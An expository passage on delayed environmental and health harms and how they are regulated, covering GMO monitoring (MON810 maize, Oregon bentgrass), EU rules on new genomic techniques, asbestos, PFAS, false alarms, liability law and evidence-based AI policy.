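Growth like this eventually stops because the population runs out of suitable land. But with a growth factor of 1.5, destroying 90 per cent of the plants in year 15 would set the grass back by less than six years. To make the population shrink, a team would have to destroy more than a third of the plants every year. Maize rarely survives without a farmer, so its growth factor in the wild is well below 1, but a perennial grass may have a much higher one.

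### How European law defines a delayed effect

Directive 2001/18/EC, the European Union's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), deals with delay more explicitly than most product rules. Its second annex, *Principles for the Environmental Risk Assessment* (2020), defines immediate effects as those observed during the release, and delayed effects as those that may become apparent only later or after the release has ended. The definition sets no time limit, so it would cover a harm that took 15 years to appear.

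The annex also distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones, which occur through a chain of events, such as a change in how farmers manage their land. According to the annex, people are likely to observe indirect effects late. The rise in human deaths after India lost its vultures was an indirect effect.

Companies must also consider "cumulative long-term effects", meaning the combined effects of all the GMOs that regulators have allowed. The directive's introduction mentions interactions between one GMO and others. As written, the requirement avoids the mistake regulators made with neonicotinoids, which they assessed one at a time.

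After approval, the company must monitor the product. An early draft of the rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, gave the purpose as tracing direct or indirect, immediate or delayed effects. There are two kinds of monitoring:

- *Case-specific monitoring* checks a particular risk that the assessment identified before release.
- *General surveillance* looks for harms that nobody predicted.

The same plant can need different monitoring depending on how it is used. *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 810 for renewal authorisation*, which covers the maize as imported food and feed, reports that regulators had found no potential environmental harm from importing it. They therefore required only general surveillance, through reports from importers and searches of the scientific literature. When farmers grow the maize in Europe, insects can become resistant to it, so its maker must also monitor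 that risk.

### What the monitoring of MON810 maize found

MON810 is a maize engineered to make Cry1Ab, a protein that kills the caterpillars of two moths, the European corn borer and the Mediterranean corn borer. Europe approved it for cultivation in 1998. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2024 season for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Farmers grew about 70,300 hectares of MON810 that year, nearly all in Spain.

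Resistance is a delayed harm because it builds up over generations of insects. To slow it, farmers with more than 5 hectares of MON810 must plant a *refuge* of ordinary maize. A caterpillar normally needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive on MON810. If the gene has a frequency of 3 per cent, about 1 insect in 1,100 has two copies (0.03²). The few survivors will probably mate with ordinary moths from the refuge, and their offspring, with one copy each, will die if they feed on MON810.

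In a survey of 250 Spanish farmers, 196 had planted refuges, 46 grew too little MON810 to need one, and eight had ignored the rule. EFSA reports 96.8 per cent compliance among the larger growers, but that figure counts the exempt farms as compliant, and without them it is 96.1 per cent. A bigger problem is that neighbouring small fields may together exceed the 5-hectare threshold without any single farmer having to plant a refuge.

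Monsanto Europe, which holds the approval, also collected caterpillars in north-eastern Spain, bred them and fed their offspring a dose of Cry1Ab that should stop more than 99 per cent from reaching the next stage of growth. The dose stopped that share of the European corn borers, but a smaller share of the Mediterranean corn borers.

| Origin of the Mediterranean corn borers | Caterpillars tested | Share stopped by Cry1Ab |
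|---|---|---|
| Huesca | 1,212 | 96.8% |
| Navarra | 1,103 | 97.5% |
| Girona | 1,009 | 91.8% |
| Reference group from an area without the maize | 1,158 | 99.0% |

About eight times as many caterpillars as expected got through in Girona, where farmers had reported unusual damage to MON810 in 2021. The share of caterpillars stopped there had been 95.7 per cent in 2022 and 93.1 per cent in 2023. Some of the decline could be chance, since caterpillars from the same parents tend to give similar results, but three years below 99 per cent are hard to dismiss.

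The company argued that results for the whole region showed no trend from 2016 to 2024. EFSA replied that resistance can begin locally, so each area needs its own comparison with the 99 per cent standard. When the company moved the survivors to MON810 leaves, two caterpillars from one Girona breeding cage grew to the next stage, but neither completed development. A parasite then destroyed the colony before the laboratory could determine whether they carried resistance genes. EFSA concluded that resistance may be evolving in Girona but is unconfirmed.

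EFSA's main criticism is that the tests are not sensitive enough. It wants them to detect a resistance gene at a frequency of 3 per cent. At a frequency *q*, only a share *q*² of insects have two copies, and the limits reported for 2024 match the frequency at which *N* adults should include one such insect:

*q*² × *N* = 1, so *q* = 1/√*N*.

The limit was 3.1 per cent with 1,036 adult Mediterranean corn borers and 7.8 per cent with 166 adult European corn borers. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of insects, so halving it takes four times as many. But collectors had found too few European corn borers at 32 of the 36 places they searched. Most of the tests on that species also lacked an untreated control group.

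EFSA prefers an F₂ screen, in which a laboratory breeds two generations from each captured female. If she or her mate carried one hidden resistant copy of the gene, about 1 in 16 of their grandchildren would have two and could survive. Each pair has four copies of the gene, so 100 families would cover 400. If none of those copies conferred resistance, the rule of three would put the frequency of resistant copies below 3/400, or 0.75 per cent. The company has agreed to use this method for Mediterranean corn borers from 2025, starting in Girona.

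General surveillance for unexpected harms found nothing in 2024, but EFSA also criticised its methods.

| Method | Result in 2024 | EFSA's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 250 Spanish farmers, with 6.1% of the MON810 area, reported no unexpected harm | It asks too little about nearby habitats and wildlife, and no Portuguese farmers took part |
| Complaint system | 436 complaints, none attributed to the insect-resistance trait | Farmers must report damage "higher than expected", which is vague |
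| Literature search | Five relevant publications out of 455 | The reasons for excluding some papers were unclear |

Even if farmers noticed every problem, the monitoring could still miss one affecting about 1.2 per cent of farms, by the rule of three. Farmers would also miss many problems. Of those who reported heavy corn borer damage, 86 per cent could not tell the two corn borer species apart, so they would be unlikely to notice a slow decline in a rare butterfly. EFSA is still unsure how much MON810 pollen reaches sensitive butterflies and moths in protected habitats, because nobody reported whether farmers had kept the maize away from those habitats.

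Existing wildlife surveys might fill this gap, but when the Spanish authorities examined surveys of pollinating insects, none recorded where maize grew or had enough geographical detail to link changes in wildlife to the crop. Spain does record the location of every MON810 plot each year, which is a better record of exposure than most products have.

EFSA concluded that more than two decades of cultivation had produced no evidence of unexpected environmental harm. This record is good evidence against large, obvious harms but much weaker evidence against subtle ones. EFSA now suggests reducing general surveillance to a better complaint system and yearly literature searches. The change would save effort on questionnaires that have found little, but neither method is likely to detect a gradual loss of wildlife that nobody is studying.

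The monitoring has been slow to improve. *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) had already found that reduced sensitivity in Mediterranean corn borers could not be ruled out. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GMOs, complains that European experts have asked for better monitoring since 2010 and that the company has never fully complied. EFSA's review lists several earlier recommendations that remain unaddressed, which supports much of this complaint.

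### The grass that escaped in Oregon

Scotts and Monsanto engineered creeping bentgrass, a perennial used on golf courses, to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. According to an article filed with the Oregon Legislature, farmers sowed 420 acres of it for seed in Jefferson County, Oregon, and 80 acres in Canyon County, Idaho. Officials had chosen the Oregon site to keep the grass away from the state's main seed-growing region.

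Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows* reports that two windstorms blew seed out of the control area in August 2003 and that surveyors identified plants outside it in 2004. Pollen had also spread the glyphosate-resistance gene. To measure this, Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, placed ordinary bentgrass around the area as sentinel plants to catch pollen. They grew seedlings from the sentinels, sprayed them with glyphosate and confirmed the result with genetic tests. They found the gene in offspring of 75 of 138 sentinel plants and 29 of 69 bentgrasses already growing there. The article filed with the legislature gives the greatest distance as 13 miles (21 km).

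This monitoring succeeded because the researchers knew what to look for and where the fields were, but they did not find every escaped population. In October 2010, seven years after the storms, a resident of Malheur County, in eastern Oregon, found grass that Roundup would not kill and sent a sample to Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University. Lies (2010), in *GM bentgrass found in Eastern Oregon*, reported that the grass was growing along several miles of irrigation canals. It had probably come from the Idaho field, since Canyon County is just across the state border.

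Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty under a 2007 settlement with the US Department of Agriculture, according to The Nature Institute. The company kept searching for the grass and spraying it with other weedkillers. In spring 2016, 13 years after the escape, it still found 424 plants in Malheur County, 441 in Jefferson County and a few in Idaho. The department nevertheless lifted its controls on the grass in 2017. Jerry Erstrom, who looks for the plants along local ditches, told High Country News that this had left the problem to farmers and the irrigation district.

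Capital Press (February 2018) reported that Scotts had found far fewer plants in Malheur County. That suggests the control work was succeeding, although the figures came from the company. Later public counts are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the grass remains in 2026.

Bentgrass is atypical of engineered crops. *“Born to Run”?* (2018), a review of engineered plants living outside cultivation, found that their added genes had entered truly wild populations in only a minority of cases. Bentgrass was one of them, partly because it could breed with wild plants of its own species and a related one. It was also unusually easy to detect, since anyone could run a first test by spraying it with Roundup. That test would not detect an escaped plant whose engineered change was to its flowering time.

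### Plants exempt from monitoring

In June 2026, the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with *new genomic techniques*, which change a plant's own DNA at chosen places or add DNA from plants it could breed with. The rules came into force on 16 July 2026 (Shaw, 2026), but most will not apply until 17 July 2028 (GMP+ International, *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted*, 2026).

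The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with limited changes that could also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding | All others made with these techniques |
| Risk assessment under GMO rules | No | Yes |
| Monitoring plan for environmental effects | No | Yes, unless the company justifies leaving it out |
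| Labelling | Seed only | Full GMO labelling |

Category 1 allows up to 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, with limits on their type and size. Bread wheat has six sets, so it could have up to 120 changes. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticidal substance cannot qualify for Category 1. MON810 and the Oregon bentgrass contain genes from species they could not breed with, so plants like them remain under the older GMO rules.

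The EU justifies the exemption by arguing that these plants carry risks comparable to those of conventional varieties, which need no such monitoring. Laboratories often cannot tell the two apart, because the same DNA change can arise by chance. Laws on food, seeds, nature protection and environmental liability still apply. Authorities can also take emergency measures against a category 1 plant that poses a serious risk (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Euroseeds (2026), which represents seed companies, welcomed the national governments' adoption of the text in April as a key step in the legislative process.

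Critics reply that a small change in DNA can have a large effect on a plant. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) describes the law as deregulation. Juhas, Bauer-Panskus and Then (2026) make the most detailed argument about AI, in *… far beyond any control or prediction*. They work for Testbiotech, a German institute critical of genetic engineering, and the Greenpeace Environment Foundation funded their report. They estimate that more than 90 per cent of plants made with the new techniques would fall into category 1. They argue that AI can help find combinations of small changes that breeding would be unlikely to produce, and can speed up the release of many such plants at once.

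Releasing more new plants raises the chance that at least one has a serious hidden effect, even if AI-designed plants are no more dangerous than others. If one new plant in 1,000 had such an effect, the chance of releasing at least one would be 1 per cent with ten releases and 63 per cent with 1,000. Supporters can answer that the same arithmetic applies to conventional breeding, which produces many new varieties without environmental monitoring. Neither side has long-term data on AI-designed crops. Juhas and colleagues found only a few plants in which AI had played a decisive part, including poplars with easier-to-process wood.

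The final law at least partly addresses two of their concerns. They warned in January that category 1 plants would not be traceable, but seed sellers will have to label them, and a public database will list them. They also worried about plants that are toxic to insects. The law excludes plants that make a known insecticidal substance from category 1, but a plant that makes a new one might still qualify.

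For delayed harm, the loss of individual monitoring plans is the more serious gap. The European Commission must monitor the effects of the law as a whole. Its first report is due three to seven years after the first plant is cleared under the new procedures, and a full evaluation follows two to three years later. If the first decision comes in 2028, the evaluation will begin between 2033 and 2038, late enough to catch some slow effects. But it will draw on sources such as official inspections, scientific papers and case studies, so to detect harm from a particular plant, someone would first have to connect a change in the countryside to that plant.

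The public database would help with that, since it will record each plant's traits and the techniques used to alter it. The law does not require it to record whether AI helped choose the changes, so it would not show which varieties came from the same design software.

### AI-designed viruses

In the experiment by King and colleagues mentioned earlier, published in *Science* in August 2026, AI models designed whole genomes for viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. As safeguards, the team used a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium and kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the AI models' training data. The team tested the viruses in the laboratory and did not release them into the environment.

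Viruses like these could one day treat infections or kill bacteria on crops. To sell one for use on crops in the EU, a company would almost certainly need approval under Directive 2001/18/EC, which counts anything that can replicate or transfer genetic material as an organism. The new exemption would not apply because it covers only plants. The EU left out microorganisms on the grounds that scientists know less about their safety.

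The company would have to assess immediate, delayed and cumulative effects before release. It would also need a monitoring plan that included general surveillance, plus case-specific monitoring if the assessment identified a particular risk. The first approval could last no more than ten years, and the company would have to report its monitoring results when it applied for renewal. Even a field trial would need a monitoring plan. A virus sold as a medicine would instead go through drug regulators, who would assess its environmental risks and monitor side effects in patients. Those patients might also need long follow-up like that used in gene therapy, depending partly on how long the virus could persist in the body.

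These duties would be hard to carry out with the methods used for MON810. A virus that kills bacteria can multiply wherever there are suitable hosts, and it can travel in water far beyond the farm that bought it. Laboratories could test water and soil for its genetic sequence, but they would have to update their tests as the virus mutated. General surveillance would be even harder, because maize growers can see and report a strange insect in their fields, but nobody would see that one kind of bacterium had become rare in a river.

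## Reviews of many cases: ignored warnings, false alarms and liability

Wildlife scientists often needed ten years or more to find the cause of a decline. In other cases somebody suspected the cause early and nobody acted. The best-known attempt to compare such cases is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. It covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, DES and tributyltin. Each chapter had to set out when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what later decision-makers could learn.

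The European Environment Agency concluded that officials had often ignored clear warnings, though it accepted that nobody could have foreseen some of the damage. Its 12 lessons included paying for long-term monitoring and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for full proof. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20 cases, some still in dispute, and again found that neglecting precaution had been damaging and costly.

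### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

Asbestos is a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral that manufacturers put in insulation, textiles and building boards. Most of these dates come from Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 review.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Mining of white asbestos begins in Canada |
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that the dust injures workers' lungs |
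| 1906 | A London doctor tells a government inquiry about a patient who said nine workmates had died |
| 1930 | The first health study finds lung scarring (asbestosis) in about a quarter of 363 workers |
| 1931 | Britain introduces rules on asbestos dust |
| 1955 | Richard Doll reports ten times the expected lung cancer among long-exposed workers |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma |
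| 1998–99 | Britain, then the EU, decides to ban white asbestos |

The 100-year gap between Deane's report and the British decision is a little misleading, because the warnings concerned different diseases. Deane described lung damage from heavy dust, which better ventilation might have prevented. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, can result from only months of exposure, and nobody had strong evidence of that before 1960, which was 38 years before the British decision.

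The British government issued rules in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did little for the insulation workers who used the products and often breathed more dust than factory workers.

The 1960 discovery resembled the one in Boston because mesothelioma, too, is normally very rare. Doctors in South Africa's mining areas traced the histories of 47 patients and found that 45 had been in contact with asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. The average latency was about 40 years.

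A ban therefore takes decades to reduce deaths. Britain had 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, compared with an average of 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Most of these deaths result from the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. With a latency of 40 years, someone first exposed in 1999 would fall ill in about 2039.

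Long latency also let the industry argue that the danger was already over. At a conference in 1964, researchers presented a study of one British factory as a sign that better dust control might have eliminated the risk. But lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and few of the factory's workers had spent that long in the cleaner conditions. By the time they had, conditions would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The developer of a drug-design system could make the same argument. If it updates its model every year, by the time a late harm appears it can truthfully say that the current version is different, and nobody will have the data to show whether that version is safer.

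### The problem with starting from disasters

All 14 hazards in the 2001 review had turned out to be harmful. The review can therefore show how often a warning came before a disaster, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. *Key Principles for the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste* (Ågerstrand, Arinaitwe and colleagues, 2023) cites the two volumes as evidence that further research largely confirmed the early findings. That is true of the cases it names, which is unsurprising given how the agency chose them.

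Most harmful products can have had early warnings even when most early warnings are wrong. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 new products are harmful, and scientists issue early warnings for 18 of the harmful products and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the 20 harmful products will find that 90 per cent had an early warning, but a regulator who receives all 116 warnings will find that only about 16 per cent are right.

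It may still make sense to act on all of them. If each restriction causes a loss of *C* and each disaster prevented would have caused a loss of *H*, acting is worthwhile when 18*H* is greater than 116*C*, or when *H* is more than about 6.4 times *C*. Asbestos would easily have met that condition, but a modest harm from a very useful medicine might not.

The choice of writers may also have made the warnings look stronger. The European Environment Agency states that most of them had taken part in the events they described. Greenberg, for instance, had helped set up Britain's first mesothelioma register, and two of the three scientists who wrote about tributyltin worked for Greenpeace. They knew their subjects well, but someone who has spent years fighting a hazard may be quick to call a thin early report "credible". The agency asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution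 but judged none of the examples suitable.

### Four false alarms out of 88

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation of a minor or imaginary risk. They accepted only four of these as real false alarms.

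In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They put each case that failed this test into one of five other groups.

| Group | Why it was not a false alarm | Example |
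|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of cases) | Evidence shows that the hazard was real | Acid rain |
| Jury still out (about a third) | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators never restricted anything | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition | The critics ignored other risks of the same activity | Nuclear power |
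| Risk–risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would have increased another | Nitrites in cured meat |

The four accepted cases are all American: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, long reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra maize planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did not return, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

The swine flu programme began after 12 soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and officials believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford's government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Later studies found that the vaccine had caused roughly one case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases. One government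 adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but his colleagues thought distribution would then take too long.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the study had counted many uncertain risks as real. Among other things, he argued, it treated disputed statistical links as proven causes and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could classify even non-existent risks as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

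The "jury still out" cases are another reason for caution, because if they all turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up more than a third of the 88. Some later evidence points that way. In a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, Karipidis and colleagues concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten years or more of use. Bans also make false alarms hard to prove, because once people stop using a product, researchers can no longer observe whether long-term users stay well.

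The study's count of false alarms also omits a false warning that did real damage. Many British parents left their children unvaccinated because of the false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism. The study excludes this case because governments never restricted the vaccine.

The 88 cases are also a list of complaints rather than a sample of regulations, so four in 88 does not measure how often precaution goes wrong. The study is good evidence against critics who present the whole list as proven overreaction, but it does not establish Hansen and Tickner's broader claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards.

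### The costs of precaution

The European Environment Agency itself acknowledges that too much precaution can prevent useful inventions and block research. These losses are hard to count. For example, nobody can identify the patients an unapproved drug would have saved.

If regulators required 15 years of safety data for rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, almost every current patient would die before it became available, even if it worked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that both action and inaction carry risks, so a rule that forbids taking serious risks without proof of safety would forbid every option.

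Supporters of precaution can reply that few of them want such a rule. Under the agency's version, regulators should weigh the likely downsides of both acting and waiting, and demand less evidence when the possible harm is large or irreversible. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the argument unsettled, because people who disagree about a new product usually disagree about those downsides.

### Why governments were slow to act on PFAS

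PFAS are a group of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that repel water and oil and break down extremely slowly. One of them is PFOA, the chemical from the Teflon plant in West Virginia. In 2024 Hansen and four colleagues applied the "Late lessons" approach to the group. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, report the four reasons they gave for the lack of effective action:

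- Authorities relied for a long time on voluntary measures by industry.
- Regulators had no accepted way to extend findings from a few well-studied chemicals to the rest of the group.
- The rules focused on "significant risks", which appear only after long and extensive use.
- By then PFAS were in so many products that replacing them was difficult and expensive.

The third and fourth reasons reinforce each other. A chemical is easy to withdraw while it has few users, but its harm is hard to see then, and by the time the harm is visible, many industries depend on the chemical. Scheringer and colleagues think the same explanation fits plastics, and they want regulators to restrict whole groups of chemicals so that a company cannot replace a banned chemical with a closely related one.

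Opponents question whether such broad groups make scientific sense. The essay *The PFAS Conundrum* (2025) criticises the EU's proposed near-universal ban partly on these grounds. Grouping drugs because the same AI system designed them would be even harder to justify. PFAS share a strong chemical bond that explains their persistence, whereas two drugs from one design system may have entirely different structures and targets. If one drug caused harm, their shared origin would be a reason to investigate the other, but weak grounds for banning it.

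### What the companies knew

Companies sometimes kept warnings from the public. In 1953 the asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found a high rate of lung cancer, and the firm's directors tried to stop him from publishing this finding, according to Gee and Greenberg. In the United States, an asbestos company refused to show the physician Irving Selikoff its records. He used trade union records instead and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure.

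For PFAS, *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examined 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006, from the files of DuPont and 3M, the two main American manufacturers. By 1970 the companies knew that the chemicals were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". The study found that industry had several results showing harm at least 21 years before similar findings became public. *On working across disciplinary boundaries* describes a 1984 DuPont meeting at which officials acknowledged a legal and medical case for eliminating PFOA but decided to reduce exposure only in ways that did not hurt the business.

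These documents are strong evidence of concealment, but they are not a representative sample of what the companies knew, because a lawyer suing DuPont obtained them. Also, a chemical that is toxic when inhaled or swallowed does not necessarily cause cancer after decades of low doses, so a warning from 1970 does not mean that the companies already knew about the later findings in people. The delay still had consequences. *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) reports that some early studies stayed private until after 2000 and that the first official risk assessments ignored them even then.

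American law already required companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of failing to do so, and the company settled for $16.45 million. Gaber and colleagues note that this was less than 2 per cent of one year's revenue from PFOA. Penalties this small are unlikely to make companies disclose risks.

Developers of AI design systems may also hold the best early evidence. Suppose a system proposes ten molecules and three damage the liver in animals. The developer drops those three and licenses the other seven to different companies. Each company will report its own results to a drug regulator, but the developer may be the only one that knows about all ten. The three failures would be a useful warning about the other seven.

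### Suing when nobody knows who made the pill

In most countries, people who sue over an injury must show which company's product caused it. Many DES daughters could not do this because about 200 companies had sold the drug, often using the same formula, and many pharmacies had discarded the records by the time the daughters fell ill.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell, who had developed a bladder tumour, could not identify the maker of the DES her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California ruled, by four votes to three, that she could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a percentage of any damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

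This *market-share liability* can make a company pay for an injury that another company caused, but over many cases the errors roughly cancel out. If a company sold 20 per cent of the DES behind 700 injuries, it probably caused about 140 of them. Paying 20 per cent of the damages in all 700 cases costs about as much as paying in full for 140.

The calculation works only if every company's product was equally dangerous, as with pills made to one formula. Many American courts have therefore refused to apply the rule to asbestos, which manufacturers used in very different products. The rule would also suit seven different drugs from one AI design system poorly. A patient would usually know who made the drug anyway, since a new medicine under patent normally has one manufacturer.

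### Time limits on late claims

A claim can also fail because the illness appeared too late. Some legal time limits start when the patient discovers the injury, so a long latency has little effect on the claim. Others start at the exposure or the sale and may expire before the patient becomes ill.

New York's time limit for suing used to run from the date of exposure, which barred many DES claims. In 1986 the state began counting from discovery of the injury and reopened expired DES and asbestos claims for one year. In Switzerland, the mechanic Hans Moor learned in 2004 that he had mesothelioma, and the courts ruled that his claim had expired ten years after his last exposure in the 1970s. The European Court of Human Rights decided in 2014, after his death, that the ruling had violated his right of access to a court.

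Fixed time limits are useful because after 30 years, witnesses have died and a company may no longer have the documents it needs to defend itself. Insurers also struggle to price a risk that never ends.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, tries to balance these interests. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The final deadline is normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

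| Example | Time from sale to illness | Within the 25-year limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented pill | 15 years | Yes |
| A DES daughter with cancer at 20 | About 20 years | Yes |
| A DES daughter with cancer at 60 | About 60 years | No |
| Mesothelioma, average case | About 40 years | No |

A claim made within the time limit may still fail, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could defeat claims over a delayed harm that nobody foresaw, although countries may remove it for some kinds of product, as Spain has long done for medicines.

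A distant lawsuit is also a weak incentive. To a company that discounts future costs at 8 per cent a year, a payment of €100 million in 15 years is equivalent to about €32 million today. The company also may not exist by then. Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of asbestos claims, although it was still profitable.

### Whether an AI developer could be liable

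The manufacturer of an AI-designed pill can be liable for injuries in the same way as the manufacturer of any other pill. Insilico Medicine designed rentosertib with its own software, so if it also sells the drug, an injured patient would not need to sue the software developer separately.

Liability is less clear when one company supplies the software and another makes the drug. The new EU directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it does not require the injured person to have used the product. A patient could therefore argue that defective drug-design software caused the injury. The developer would have good counterarguments. The directive makes suppliers liable for defective components, but a pill contains no software. The directive's introduction also states that information is not a product, and a proposed molecule looks much like information. In addition, the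 drug company chose and tested the molecule, and a regulator approved it. The patient would probably lose, though courts have not settled the question.

American courts have made a similar distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher was not liable. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software might also be a product, but a drug-design system has features of both the book and the charts.

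The patient could instead try to prove that the developer had been careless, for example by ignoring signs that its model missed a known kind of toxicity. That would require internal records. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The Product Liability Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but this helps only if the evidence still exists. A drug company could also sue its software supplier, subject to the limits in their contract.

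Product liability law offers little remedy for harm to wild animals such as vultures, because nobody owns them, or for harm from policies such as city ordinances, because they are not products. A separate EU law on environmental damage covers the release of engineered organisms, with a limit of 30 years after the event that caused the damage.

### Acting before proof

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. AI systems can gain abilities quickly and unexpectedly. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared or too late to prevent harm.

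The report was mainly about sudden advances in what AI systems can do. Evidence of a delayed harm emerges slowly because the illness takes years to appear, and faster research may not help.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information, and the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore favour rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register AI systems, document them and report incidents. The history of PFAS supports their point about private information. But people cite PFAS because the early warnings about it were right, so the case does not show that warnings about AI are as reliable.

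In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical of restricting AI because of speculative risks. They argue that limiting who may build powerful models would concentrate power and could leave society less able to cope with failures. They prefer measures that would be useful under many different predictions, including gathering better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong.

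The two sides therefore disagree much more about restrictions than about keeping records. A requirement to record which system designed a drug would cost little if the drug proved safe, and governments could drop it later. But records do not protect people who take the drug before its harm appears, and regulators would still have to decide at the outset whether to allow its sale.
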